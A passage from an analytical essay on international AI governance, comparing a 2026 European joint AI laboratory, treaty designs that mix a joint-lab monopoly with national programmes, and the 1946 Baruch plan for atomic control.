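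Members of a capacity-building project contribute money or computing time and receive a fair share of both for their scientists. National programmes don't have to change and may gain from the extra machines. But sharing fairly makes it harder to train large models. In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations counted some 32,000 AI chips, most of them older and slower, in the eight supercomputers of EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing programme. Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million chips by the end of that year. EuroHPC spreads its spending over many sites, so many countries got a useful machine, but no single machine could receive more than about 5,000 of Nvidia's newest processors, too few to train a frontier model.

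### The European Future AI Initiative

Seven European states are setting up a joint laboratory that combines research with shared computing. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative with the European Commission, according to *L'Europe lance EFAI*, the French presidency's announcement of 2 December 2026. They will pool public computing capacity and private investment to create the laboratory.

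The project probably grew out of the European Frontier AI Initiative, which France, Germany and the Commission announced in November 2025. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers*, reported that the initiative had the backing of 30 leading researchers and would start in late March. If the two are the same project, it launched about eight months late and with five more governments.

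Libnanews, a Lebanese news site that reported on the communiqué, describes two bodies. The states will pool their computing capacity through a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal form that EU law provides for joint projects of member states. The consortium will own the laboratory, a non-profit European company that will hire researchers, choose projects and divide the computing time among them. An advisory committee will help select the director, the first research topics and the rules for allocating public resources. Each country still has to complete its own procedures for joining, and the founders had not set up either body at the launch.

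The French presidency values the resources for the first phase at more than a billion euros, not all of it in cash. Private partners have pledged 800 million euros over five years in money, computing time and engineering help. The founding partners include AMD, an American chip designer, and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of a German retail group. Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* attributes the whole private pledge to these two firms. The communiqué does not break the sum down by company, so outsiders can't tell how much money the laboratory will have for salaries.

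The states are also studying whether to provide 100 million hours of computing on graphics processors (GPUs, the chips used for most AI work) each year for five years, but they have not yet committed to this. Libnanews points out that the value of the hours depends on the type of machine and on whether the laboratory can use enough GPUs at once for its largest experiments. The founders have not named the sites or divided the hours among the states.

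Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes the project as a laboratory for frontier models that will reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers. The laboratory's stated research aims, however, are models of the physical world, which predict how a scene will change after an action, along with new learning methods, simulation and tools for scientific research. Super Express also reports that the laboratory will look beyond today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Its director, once appointed, will choose the first programmes.

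Operations should begin in the second quarter of 2027, when the organisers expect to announce further contributors. Other states may join. The founders say they favour open science and hope for spin-off companies, but they have set no licence terms for results or model weights. Those terms will determine how much of this material a university in a non-member country gets, and will also affect security. The Centre for Future Generations warned in *Frontier AI initiative*, a commentary on the earlier plan, that valuable research on reliable AI would attract spies, and advised the laboratory to protect its sensitive work.

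Nobody has asked any other European laboratory to stop its work. At the same Paris summit, the French company Mistral and the Dutch manufacturer ASML announced that they would develop computing capacity for advanced AI models. Mistral, BMW and Siemens will build models for designing and testing vehicles, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). The new laboratory may compete with such firms for engineers, but it may also supply them with ideas, since its founders want to hand over promising results to new companies.

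### CERN and its neighbours

Many proposals for an international AI laboratory borrow CERN's name, and CERN itself operated alongside national laboratories. Twelve European states signed its founding convention in 1953. The convention required CERN to publish its results and avoid military work, but it did not require members to give up any of their own research. France opened a large accelerator at Saclay in 1958, West Germany founded DESY in Hamburg in 1959, and Britain built two accelerators during the 1960s.

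The CERN convention left governments free to keep their national programmes, but larger machines later made this harder to afford. Britain couldn't pay for both a leading national programme and its share of CERN's next big accelerator, so it closed its electron machine, NINA, in 1977 and its proton machine, Nimrod, in 1978. Germany kept DESY running and specialised in kinds of collision that CERN did not offer. A joint laboratory can therefore shrink national programmes even when governments are free to keep them, and finance ministries may welcome that.

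CERN also spent years behind a foreign competitor. Its Proton Synchrotron reached the highest energy in the world in late 1959, but Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States overtook it within a year. Brookhaven then made several of the most important discoveries in the field, including a second kind of neutrino in 1962. CERN's first Nobel Prize was for the W and Z particles, which it found only in 1983. The American government cancelled a much larger accelerator in 1993 because of its cost, and Fermilab closed its main collider in 2011. CERN was then the only laboratory working at the highest energies, though no law had given it that position.

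This is encouraging for anyone who fears that a joint laboratory must lead at once or fail, but coming second was easier in physics than it would be in AI. In 1952 Brookhaven's physicists told visitors from CERN about a new way to focus particle beams, and CERN redesigned its accelerator around the idea. The leading AI companies, by contrast, keep their best methods secret. Brookhaven also published its discoveries, so European physicists who came second lost prestige but could still use the results. A government without its own frontier model gets only the access that a model's owner chooses to sell.

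### Whether such a laboratory would fall behind

Sceptics expect a new laboratory to trail the leading companies as long as those companies keep scaling up. A LessWrong post that called a CERN for AI a distraction put the gap at two or three model generations. The European initiative's computing plan allows a rough test of the sceptics' view.

A hundred million GPU-hours a year is equivalent to about 11,400 GPUs running continuously. If each does 4×10^14 useful operations a second, as assumed above, they perform roughly 1.4×10^26 FLOP in a year. Training Grok 4, which will be almost two years old when the laboratory opens, took about 5×10^26 FLOP by outside estimate. The laboratory would need its whole allowance for three and a half years to match that one training run. The founders haven't named a chip, so its speed here is an assumption, and faster chips would raise the total. Private partners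 may also add computing time.

The total would still be enough to break some of the treaties in the previous section. A single model trained on one year's allowance would exceed MAGIC's limit of 10^24 FLOP more than a hundred times over, but stay well below the 10^27 FLOP at which Forethought's Intelsat for AGI begins to require approval. A laboratory far from the frontier can therefore still train models of a size that a monopoly design reserves for its own laboratory.

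The table compares the initiative with other computing plans, using figures from the Centre for Future Generations and the Oxford Martin School for the other plans. The chips differ in speed, so the table gives only orders of magnitude.

| Computers | Date | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| European Future AI Initiative, public time under study | from 2027 | about 11,400, running all year |
| Jupiter, a German public supercomputer | 2025 | 24,000 |
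| All eight EuroHPC supercomputers | 2024 | 32,000, mostly older models |
| One EU gigafactory, as first planned | 2027 | more than 100,000 |
| Microsoft's reported target | end of 2024 | 1.8 million |

The European initiative's funding also looks small. The private pledge averages 160 million euros a year, while Oxford Martin School puts the cost of training Grok 4 at $480 million, without salaries. The initiative's resources are about a thirtieth of the 30 to 35 billion euros that the Centre for Future Generations wanted for computing over three years. Oxford Martin School's projections imply that building the world's leading cluster anew in 2026, 2027 and 2028 would cost about $37 billion in all, so a laboratory with the Centre's proposed budget could plausibly have stayed near the frontier if those projections were right. But the Centre's blueprint also cites a forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner,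 a former OpenAI researcher, that clusters will cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2028, and on that forecast the money would run out early.

According to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026), an EU envoy gave Europe that long in late November 2026. A laboratory that opens in the second quarter of 2027 would have perhaps five to fourteen months of that left. The gigafactories could give it much more computing power, since one of the planned size has nearly nine times as many chips as the laboratory's public allowance represents. But Oxford Martin School had counted on five of them by 2027, and the EU only opened its call for bids in mid-2026.

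On this evidence, the European laboratory will not match the leading companies at large language models, but that is not its main aim. A new learning method may first show its value in small experiments, so a group looking for one needs good people and many modest runs more than a single enormous run. However, models of the physical world learn from huge quantities of video, and if one of the laboratory's ideas works, someone will have to scale it up. The founders may be content for a company to do that, in which case Europe would get a successful company but not necessarily a public model.

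The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) adds that a non-profit laboratory can do research that companies have less reason to do. Companies have to release products quickly to please investors and keep up with rivals, so they favour work that will improve the next model. A laboratory without that pressure could spend years making AI more reliable and easier to understand, which is also where CFG hopes Europe will find customers. This seems the best argument for the initiative as it stands, because it doesn't require the laboratory to outspend its rivals, although it does require governments not to interfere when a foreign model makes headlines.

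The blueprint relies more on using limited resources cleverly. It cites DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, which came close to the frontier while spending less than the leaders. But the leading companies can copy any method that a rival publishes and apply it with more chips. Some savings also depend on having built at scale first. The Centre for Future Generations noted that OpenAI could make a model as good as GPT-4 for a hundredth of the price only after it had built GPT-4. The Oxford Martin School itself concedes that bridge powers would probably need significantly more investment to keep up as the frontier advances.

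The blueprint's fallback argument is that a joint laboratory would be worth having even in second place. It would attract researchers home, assemble good data and strengthen its members' hand in negotiations. If AI progress stalls, the members will have spent modest sums on useful infrastructure, and if it continues, they will be glad they started. This supports starting a laboratory, but a laboratory in second place would be a fast follower, and the blueprint elsewhere warns states against "fast-following", or copying the leaders' advances from a little way behind. It warns that followers may have to keep paying to catch up while the leaders reinvest their profits and pull away.

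Unlike an ordinary follower, a joint laboratory would own its models. Anyone can already download open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Oxford Martin School estimates that these are as little as three months behind the best closed models on some capabilities, and more than six months behind overall. A joint laboratory that trails the best closed models by two years would therefore give its members a worse model than they could get for free. They would be paying for insurance in case foreign developers change their licences or their governments stop them from publishing, and for a team that knows how to train the next model.

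A joint laboratory could protect its members against losing access to American models, but it would do little for them if Washington also cut off the chips, unless they had stockpiled enough beforehand or learned to make their own. Oxford Martin School acknowledges that advanced computing in practice means American-made GPUs, and that its plan assumes continued access to them. AMD, one of the European initiative's two named founding partners, is also an American company.

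## Designs that combine a monopoly with coexistence

A treaty can reserve part of frontier development for a joint laboratory and leave the rest to governments and companies. Drafters have defined the boundary by an amount of training compute, a date, a group of countries, or a few data centres. Any of these boundaries can move after states sign, so a state that agreed to a mixed design may be under a monopoly some years later. Before signing, a state needs to know what would move the boundary and whether the change would require its further consent.

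### By level

*A Narrow Path* is a plan from ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than people. Its lead author is Miotti, who wrote the policy papers on MAGIC. Governments would first adopt national measures strict enough to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. They would then set up international institutions so that rivalry between states did not undo those measures. Researchers would wait until then to develop the science for very capable AI that people can control. The plan includes a joint laboratory, GUARD, and a ban on its competitors.

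The ban would not apply to most AI work. Under the April 2025 edition of *A Narrow Path*, developers would need a licence to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and could not train one with more than 10^27 (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). They would also need a licence to make an existing model more capable, however little compute the change took.

GUARD's special position depends on whether the upper limit of 10^27 FLOP applies to it. If only GUARD may exceed the limit, it has a monopoly on AI above 10^27 FLOP but short of superintelligence, which the plan prohibits for everyone for the 20 years. If the limit also applies to GUARD, it is one licensed developer among several.

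In April 2025 the ceiling of 10^27 FLOP was a cap that no training run had reached. Grok 4, released that July, took about half as much compute, and Miotti's MAGIC papers had proposed a limit a thousand times lower than the ceiling. But the largest training runs had been growing about 4.5 times a year. At that rate they would have passed the ceiling around the start of 2026, making it a total ban on national frontier programmes. A leading state that signed in 2025 would have given up no training runs at first, but would have had to give up its frontier programme within a year, even though the text had not changed. A country whose best developers worked at the scale of GPT-4 would have needed licences throughout and would have been little affected when the ceiling began to bind.

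The plan also limits the speed of computers, and these limits could constrain developers much sooner. Koopmanschap and Barten put the licensing threshold at 10^17 operations a second and the maximum at 10^19, which is roughly the peak speed of ten thousand H100s. If the maximum applies to any single cluster, Germany would have to break up Jupiter, which has 24,000 chips, or slow it down when it joined. A machine running at the maximum speed would need more than three years to reach the training ceiling. This is presumably deliberate, because it gives inspectors years to notice a developer trying to break the training limit using only lawful machines.

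Drafters can also define the levels by risk. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, by Cass-Beggs and others, would reserve very high-risk AI for the joint laboratory. States would license higher-risk AI under common safety standards and would not coordinate rules for low-risk AI. A council would make the key political decisions with advice from a scientific commission, and an agency would set and monitor standards.

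This looks sounder than letting the laboratory set its own threshold, as MAGIC would. But the council or the agency might later move a class of systems from "higher" to "very high" risk. A licensed national programme would then have to close, even if its government had signed nothing new, unless the drafters gave states a right to refuse.

All these designs need a level that is too dangerous for a company but acceptable for a joint laboratory, so the objection to MAGIC's exemption applies to them too. Critics add that if crossing the ceiling is clearly safe, governments will want to cross it for their own medical and military projects. A rule without exceptions, like the one in Miotti's draft compute-cap treaty, is also easier to defend to a government that has just closed its own programme.

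A government that adopted the national measures in *A Narrow Path* would give up the largest training runs and accept licensing. It would also ban AIs that substantially improve other AIs, systems that can escape human control, and agents that pursue open-ended goals of their own. The first ban covers systems that developers find by mathematical optimisation instead of writing by hand, which includes chatbots and nearly all other useful AI today. A chatbot that helped engineers improve its successor might therefore be illegal.

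The same government would not yet have promised anything about GUARD, the joint laboratory. GUARD belongs to the international phase and would need a treaty, which each state could still decline. Once a state ratified the treaty, it would be bound by the reserved zone, and more training runs would fall inside that zone as they grew.

### By time

The agreement drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would stop frontier development first and start a joint project later. Scher and colleagues note that others have proposed a joint global project to avoid a race. They don't think this is enough, because they believe nobody, including an international body, yet knows how to align very advanced AI with human values.

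The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement. Under the council, a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and checks. Members would forbid new training above a low ceiling, 10^24 FLOP in the draft. They would find the AI chips on their territory, move them into monitored facilities and track new chips from the factory. They would also forbid research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. States that stayed outside would face export controls on chips, sanctions and visa bans, and the coalition would disrupt a project to build superintelligence if necessary. The draft includes a plan for moving from present arrangements to this system in stages.

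MIRI wants every country covered because a partial halt gains little time. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A halt by the United States and China without enforcement elsewhere would probably gain a couple of years. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would also allow only its parties to carry out AI work that needs international supervision, or to own chips that might lead to superintelligence without supervision. A state that refused to sign would therefore lose more than the frontier work it hoped to continue.

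No frontier laboratory of any kind exists during the halt, so the agreement is neither a monopoly nor coexistence. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines how such a halt might end, which most proposals treat briefly. He quotes MIRI's condition for ending it, a "globally-monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution". Other conditions include strong control of misuse and proliferation, and an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work.

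Finke distinguishes a termination condition, which ends the agreement, from a relaxation condition, which only raises its limits and can do so in steps. This distinction determines what happens to other laboratories when the joint project opens. MIRI's condition is for ending the agreement, which on its face would free everyone and leave the project to compete with national and company laboratories. Finke assumes instead that everyone outside the project would stay under the original restrictions, which would give the project a monopoly from the day it opens. Because the same condition can lead to either coexistence or a monopoly, a state agreeing to the halt would want the text to specify which.

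On the first day a member gives up all new frontier training, the freedom to place its AI chips where it likes, and some lines of research. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement forgoes beneficial uses of AI, costs industry and investors money, may leak secrets through inspections, creates some openings for authoritarian control, and would require the United States to give up its technological lead. Later a member would lose independent control over how development resumes. Nothing obliges a member to help found the joint project, but the halt cannot end until somebody founds it, and MIRI expects the halt to last decades if necessary.

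This gives some states a veto over ending the halt. Finke argues that if the condition requires a particular state to belong to the project, that state has considerable influence over the halt, because it can keep the halt in place by staying out. MIRI's wording names no required members, but a project that the United States or China refused to join could hardly count as globally monitored. Finke adds that the halt might continue long after the danger had passed even without a deliberate veto. A successful joint project could become powerful compared with any single member, so few governments would make creating one a goal.

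The veto adds little to the power of the two founding members if the Executive Council already cannot change anything without both of them. It would matter more for a third state whose participation the others had made a requirement, since that state could ask for concessions in return for taking part.

Finke grades possible conditions by how well they track the real risk, how easily parties could tell that the conditions had been met, how much sovereignty they leave to states, and how much precedent they have. "Preparedness" in the table means progress in safety research and in society's ability to cope with advanced AI.

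| Condition for relaxing the halt | Tracks the risk | Easy to verify | Leaves sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A fixed period has passed | Low | High | Medium | High |

These grades are one researcher's judgements, and he gives most weight to tracking the risk and next most to sovereignty. The joint project scores no higher than medium on either. It is easy to check whether a laboratory exists, but its existence is weak evidence that it knows how to proceed safely. A laboratory would make it easier to spend more on safety, but it would still have to decide when to start and stop its own work. On these grades, preparedness is a better condition than the laboratory, though it is harder to specify. MIRI's list also includes evidence on alignment, so a new laboratory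 alone would not end its halt.

Finke recommends a five-year halt, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions by then, they could extend the halt by two years or let it end. A state could also withdraw after extraordinary events. A state that refuses to cooperate would help end the halt under Finke's timetable, whereas under MIRI's condition it prolongs the halt. A state that was ahead before the halt, and expected to be ahead after it, would probably prefer Finke's version. He also suggests naming a smaller group of signatories whose agreement would be enough to move to the next phase. This would remove most vetoes, but the consent of states outside the group would no longer be required.

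### By membership

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield proposes four institutions. Each government would regulate large training runs at home. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would harmonise these national rules and monitor compliance. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would let countries import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified their rules. The fourth institution, an American-led partnership, would train frontier models. Countries outside the partnership could still join the inspection and chip agreements.

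Each institution would grow in stages. Companies would first notify their government of a planned frontier training run, then submit a risk assessment, and eventually might need approval before starting. The agency would build on the existing network of national AI safety institutes, starting with tests of frontier models and later trying out inspections of data centres. The chip agreement would start with a registry that gives each advanced chip its own identity, and later add audits and build security features into the chips.

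During the partnership's pilot, the design is plain coexistence. American companies continue to train their own models, and countries outside the alliance may train theirs. Those countries must accept inspections if they want chips, but the inspections are meant to make frontier training known, safe and secure, and they do not prohibit it. A state with certified rules could train as large a model as it could pay for.

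The monopoly begins inside the alliance, at the stage Belfield calls "Fold in remaining projects". Companies might join by contract because the partnership had more money and more chips. The alliance would then have one dominant developer, but not a monopoly in the strict sense, because the law would still allow a newcomer to start another. Governments might instead refuse everyone else permission to train, which would create a strict monopoly. They could have the legal means by that stage, because domestic rules would already require approval for large training runs and make a company's access to large numbers of advanced chips depend on compliance.

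Even then, the monopoly would apply only within the alliance. An outsider with certified rules could keep its laboratory unless the alliance changed its terms for selling chips or the later agreements with adversaries required the laboratory to close.

The United States would give up some money and control at the start, when it admitted allies to the pilot. Allies would contribute in the hope of influencing a project they could not afford alone, and companies would accept more supervision. The later stages would require much greater sacrifices, above all from companies whose independent frontier work would be absorbed into the partnership. No partner would be committed to those stages at the outset, because the partners would scale up their investment according to how the pilot went. A country outside the partnership would commit early to inspection, and would find that commitment the hardest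 to undo because its supply of chips would depend on it.

Belfield expects the partnership to be more legitimate, more secure and less adversarial than a project run by a technology company or a single state. Its members would probably see it as more legitimate than either. The claim that it would be less adversarial is harder for outsiders to accept, because the alliance would consolidate its projects before negotiating with its adversaries.

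The alliance's leverage comes from the chip supply chain. Belfield notes that the nuclear goods under international export control each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. He says there would be much less reason to pursue the scheme if scaling stopped working, or if better algorithms or training spread over many sites made large concentrations of chips unnecessary. He thinks building the institutions could take years or decades, which leaves plenty of time for such changes.

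### By place

Governments could also let frontier work continue under several owners, but only in certain places. The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal, would create an international organisation to gather most frontier computing power into a few secure sites, starting with existing large training centres. All AI research above a compute threshold would have to take place there. Both the organisation and the member states would monitor the work and have means of stopping it.

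In the early stage, an American company and a Chinese one could each go on training models in a supervised centre. This is coexistence under common supervision, and it requires much less of states than closing their programmes would. But under the strategy the organisation could also merge the sites, and members would run models that it had developed. The monopoly therefore begins when the organisation starts deciding what to train, instead of only approving other people's training runs. Members could see a merger of sites, but they would find it much harder to date or challenge a gradual shift from supervising projects to directing them.

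The organisation would initially model its governance on the European Coal and Steel Community, which six western European states founded in 1951. A High Authority with strong executive powers supervised the coal and steel industries, while ministers from the member states and a parliamentary assembly could check its power. The precedent suits the strategy's early stage better than its later one, because the High Authority regulated mines and steelworks that companies and governments continued to own, and it did not become the only producer of steel.

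On joining, a member would give up control over where its largest computers stood and who could switch them off. It would give up more each year, because the strategy calls for lowering the threshold as algorithms improve. By its estimate, better training methods and improvements made after training together multiply the effective power of the same hardware by about ten a year. A threshold that fell at that rate from 10^27 FLOP would reach 10^25, below the scale of GPT-4, in two years. By then, universities and ordinary companies would need to work at the organisation's sites, even though no government had signed a second treaty.

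The strategy protects against abuse by setting a low bar for stopping work. A large minority of members, for example 30%, could halt a dangerous project even against the organisation's wishes, so no group of powerful states could shield one. The most capable states would also keep the option of using force against a site as a last resort. With one vote per state, 12 of 40 members could stop all frontier work, even if none of them had an AI programme of its own to lose. This protects small countries from a captured organisation, and it also lets them bargain over matters unrelated to safety. Finke's required member could only delay the opening of a joint project, whereas this minority could interrupt one already running.

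Unusually, this design is meant to return some computing power to states as conditions become more stable. The organisation would move towards a mainly monitoring role, and governments would regain a larger share of computing power to run its models for approved uses. Quotas would reflect population and need, which would favour countries that have few chips today. However, the strategy sets no date or test for this return, and the organisation's leaders and the other members would judge whether conditions were stable enough. Each member would have to transfer its computers at the start, with only an expectation of getting some back.

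## The 1946 plan for an international atomic monopoly

Governments have negotiated once before over giving an international body the sole right to develop a dangerous technology. In June 1946, ten months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It offered to turn its atomic plants over to such a body, and eventually to give up its bombs, if all other countries accepted the same rules. The talks ended in 1949 without a treaty. The episode can show how rivals respond to the offer of a monopoly, but not whether a monopoly would have prevented an arms race, because this one never operated.

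### From inspection to ownership

A committee under Dean Acheson, then Under Secretary of State, prepared the American position. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency, led the five consultants who gave the committee technical advice. The others were J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, and three company executives. Their work is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

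Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, first considered the obvious scheme, in which states would promise not to make bombs and inspectors would check that they kept their word. They unanimously rejected it. A country that wants nuclear power and a country that wants a bomb take mostly the same steps. Both mine uranium, then either enrich it (raise the share of the isotope uranium-235) or irradiate it in a reactor to make plutonium. An inspector at an enrichment plant would therefore have to work out what its owners meant to do with the product. The consultants cited an estimate that guarding a single plant against diversion would take 300 inspectors, who would have to check up on employees as well as instruments. They doubted that good scientists would want the job, and thought that inspectors who did no research of their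 own might not recognise a plant that used a new method.

The consultants therefore proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations own and run every dangerous activity, while states and companies could do the rest under licence. If only the Authority may mine uranium, a state that opens a mine has broken the treaty whatever it plans to do with the ore. In the consultants' words, "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal." Other governments would not have to wait for proof that somebody was building a bomb. A cheat would have to hide every forbidden step from the mine to the weapon, because the discovery of any one of them would be enough to show a violation.

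The Authority would also do research, including on atomic explosives, because only the best-informed body could tell where new dangers lay. This is an early argument for an international laboratory that builds things over one that only inspects. The research would also mean that the body enforcing the ban knew more about bombs than anyone else, which is close to what critics of MAGIC fear from a single AI laboratory.

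### Dangerous and safe work

The consultants called an activity dangerous if it helped to solve any of three problems: obtaining the raw materials, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, and making weapons from them. This covered uranium mining, enrichment, plutonium production and research on explosives. They considered small research reactors and radioactive tracers for medicine safe. They also considered larger power reactors safe if they had some supervision and ran on "denatured" fuel, which the Authority would have mixed with other material to make it unsuitable for bombs.

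The plan deliberately kept the monopoly as small as security seemed to allow, since too much centralisation might make safety seem not worth the sacrifice. Even so, the Authority would have produced about half of all atomic electricity, because every kilowatt from a safe power reactor required about another kilowatt from the dangerous plants that made its fuel.

Part of this division relied on a form of denaturing that is not technically possible, as *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the episode for lessons about AI, points out. The problem is clearest for plutonium. Diluting uranium-235 does make it useless for a bomb, but a state with an enrichment plant can reverse the process. The consultants expected the boundary to move as knowledge advanced and wanted the Authority to keep re-examining it. They did not decide whether a change would need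 the consent of governments, of the Security Council or only of the Authority. The same question arises for AI proposals that let a joint laboratory or a council revise a compute threshold.

### Surviving a seizure

The Authority's plants would have to be on some country's territory, and a United Nations guard could do little against the host's army. The consultants therefore wanted to spread the plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one government seized those within its borders, others could seize the ones within theirs and not be at a disadvantage. The Authority would also keep its stocks of bomb material as small as it sensibly could.

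A seizure would give an early and unmistakable warning. The consultants estimated that the seizing state would need a year or more to make enough weapons to affect the outcome of a war, according to a chapter reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan at the United Nations, was less confident. He thought a state might produce its first bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. The estimates are compatible because a state would have its first bomb before it had enough to affect a war.

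The drawback of spreading the plants was that the Soviet Union would have had atomic plants on its territory, run by an organisation that recruited its staff from many nations. The consultants accepted that atomic skills would spread because they expected the American monopoly to disappear anyway. They reported a general view that the situation would change profoundly within five to twenty years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb three years after their report.

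### Who would go first

Baruch addressed the twelve members of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. He kept the idea of an international monopoly but made the plan easier on business by no longer requiring the Authority to run every mine itself. He also made it tougher on offenders by having states agree in advance on penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb, seizing a plant or interfering with the Authority's work. Each of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto a punishment, and Baruch insisted that no veto should protect a violator because, he said, "The bomb does not wait upon debate" (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946).

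The order of the steps mattered at least as much. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after states had agreed on an adequate system of control, put it into effective operation and set up punishments for violations. One of the Authority's first jobs would be to survey the world's uranium, including the Soviet Union's. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this sequence as a hidden American veto, because the Soviet Union would reveal secret information at the start, while the United States would give up little early on and could abandon the process without losing much.

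Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed roughly the reverse. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty coming into force. Each country would punish violations under its own laws. One committee under the Security Council would organise exchanges of scientific information, another would monitor compliance, and the veto would remain. The United States would thus have destroyed its bombs before anyone had built a system for detecting new ones.

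On 30 December 1946, ten members of the Commission voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, never adopted the plan. The Commission produced two more reports and admitted deadlock in the last one, in May 1948.

### Why the plan failed

*The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the United States Congress, organises the dispute around the form of control, the order of the steps and enforcement. The two governments disagreed on all three, but some of these disagreements explain the failure better than others.

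The veto got a great deal of attention but probably mattered least. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately complained that Baruch's clause was "unrealistic". Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the clause probably had no strategic value, since the only real sanction against a great power that broke the agreement would be a threat of war. The other members could make that threat with or without a vote. Baruch lost a good deal of goodwill over a rule that added little to the Authority's power. Even without the clause, the Soviet Union would still have faced foreign ownership of its uranium and an American arsenal that would last for years.

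Inspection was a real obstacle, though the Soviet position on it shifted. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, traces the shift through Stalin's cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned that the delegation's position was weak because it appeared to oppose verification altogether. Within weeks Stalin had told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, and in November he approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. Moscow had made a concession on inspection but had not changed its position on international ownership. The consultants had concluded that inspection alone would fail, so Moscow was offering the scheme that the American plan had been designed to avoid.

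The order of the steps is a better explanation, because each government asked the other to take the larger risk first. The Acheson-Lilienthal report was public, so Soviet officials could read its assurance that the United States would remain in a favourable position if the plan collapsed at any point in the transition. The consultants regarded the timetable as a matter for negotiation that would affect whether states accepted the plan but not whether it worked. They were right about the engineering, but the plan could not work if the Soviet Union refused it. The issue remained after Baruch left. In 1948 Soviet delegates had instructions to treat a proposed system of production quotas as useless without a prohibition of atomic weapons.

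It is unclear whether a fairer timetable would have succeeded. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and both countries continued their programmes during the talks. The United States exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. This is strong insider testimony, although it came long after the events and Gromyko had defended the Soviet position in public. He explained that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons, so Soviet determination may have depended partly on what Moscow expected from Washington. Holloway cautions that the careful attention to the talks in the cables does not mean that Stalin or his foreign minister, Molotov, thought an agreement possible or even desirable.

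Zaidi and Dafoe call the plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. By mid-1946, they write, the American administration had lost whatever hope it had of agreement, and both governments were negotiating for propaganda. On this evidence, the Soviet bomb programme was probably enough on its own to cause the failure. Nobody can be sure, because no American government ever offered to disarm early in exchange for controls.

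### Inspectors instead of owners

The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, with the Soviet Union among its founders. It had much less power than the Authority would have had. It promoted civilian nuclear energy and checked that countries did not divert the materials and equipment under its supervision to military use. States kept their national programmes and owned their own mines, reactors and enrichment plants.

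The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, signed from 1968 and in force since 1970, is a bargain between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, which are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return they keep a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and all parties undertake to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Belfield's AI proposal follows this model, with a coexistence regime that has an inspectorate instead of a joint laboratory.

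The Non-Proliferation Treaty brought back the problem that the 1946 consultants had tried to remove. A non-nuclear state may lawfully enrich uranium, as Japan, Germany and Brazil do, so an enrichment plant is not in itself evidence of a weapons programme. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency take measurements, seal containers and watch cameras to check that no material goes missing. The agency covers the whole world with a few hundred inspectors, about as many as the 1946 estimate required for one plant. The consultants underestimated what instruments and accounting could achieve at declared sites, but they were right to worry about undeclared ones. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while the agency was inspecting its declared facilities, and the world learned how large the programme was only after the 1991 war. North Korea later withdrew from the treaty.

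Still, the regime has done better than many people expected. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and by most counts nine have them today. The regime did much less to limit the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union. Their combined arsenals grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, and the treaty later accepted both countries as nuclear powers. The partial measures also came late, beginning eight years after the first Soviet test ended the American monopoly.

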